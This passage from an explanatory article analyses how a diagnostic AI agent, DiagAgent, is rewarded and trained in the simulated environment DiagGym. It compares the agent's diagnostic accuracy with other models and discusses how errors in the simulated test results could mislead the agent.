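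An unreported test therefore gets a result but slightly lowers the reward. Suppose the reference list has five examinations, and the agent orders four of them plus one other. F1 is then 2 × 4/(5 + 5), or 0.80. If the agent also orders *Brucella* serology, which isn't on the list, F1 falls to 8/11, or 0.73, and the reward drops by about 0.036. The order is worthwhile only if it raises the probability of a correct diagnosis by more than 3.6 percentage points.

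Qiu and colleagues hope that training in a simulated environment will produce better strategies than human doctors use, but this part of the reward encourages the agent to do what the doctors did. The list also reflects hindsight, because DeepSeek-v3 made it by keeping the tests most informative about the final diagnosis and leaving out inessential routine ones. The agent therefore earns more for tests that turned out to matter than for tests that were reasonable at the time.

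Qiu and colleagues compared several ways of training the agent based on Qwen2.5-14B, using full work-ups on 750 patients from MIMIC-IV. The two trial-and-error versions began with a short round of imitation on 1,000 cases and did not build on the fully imitative version in the second row:

| Training | Correct diagnoses | F1 for examinations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9% | 19.7% |
| Imitating recorded work-ups | 47.6% | 39.7% |
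| Trial and error, without the F1 reward | 58.3% | 35.4% |
| Trial and error, with the F1 reward | 62.7% | 43.7% |

These figures can't be compared with LA-CDM's 81.3%, because LA-CDM only had to choose between four diseases. DiagAgent led the best competing model by about 11 points, but DiagGym generated the results of the tests the models ordered, and only DiagAgent had trained with DiagGym. On patients from three other sources, its lead was under four points (63.8% against 60.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet). DiagGym supplied the results there too, so that comparison tests DiagAgent on new patients but not on results from elsewhere.

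DiagAgent learned more than patterns specific to DiagGym. It also scored highest on diagnosis in the step-by-step test with real results, although that test couldn't show whether the agent had learned to overvalue certain examinations.

For example, suppose CT scans detect 95% of appendicitis cases in reality but 99% in the simulation, and both real and generated scans are normal in 97% of patients without appendicitis. If the agent starts with a 50% probability of appendicitis, a normal scan should lower it to about 5%. An agent that learned from the generated scans would lower it to about 1%, and might send a patient with appendicitis home. The risk is probably greatest for tests that the doctors had a reason not to order. If a world model generates MRI results that show spinal infections too often in patients who never had the scan, the agent will learn to order MRI scans that would find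 little in a real hospital.

In related work, *The Average Patient* reports that a depression screening model trained on simulated patients was less accurate and gave less reliable probabilities than one trained on real people with matching total scores. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that DiagGym may reflect the emergency and intensive-care patients in its data, and that it predicts text without a verified model of how diseases work.

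Unlike DiagAgent, LA-CDM practised choosing another test when the one it ordered was unavailable. This is a practical advantage because real hospitals also lack some tests. Neither team tested its agent with the other's kind of reply. Such a test would show how much of what each agent learned depends on the environment.
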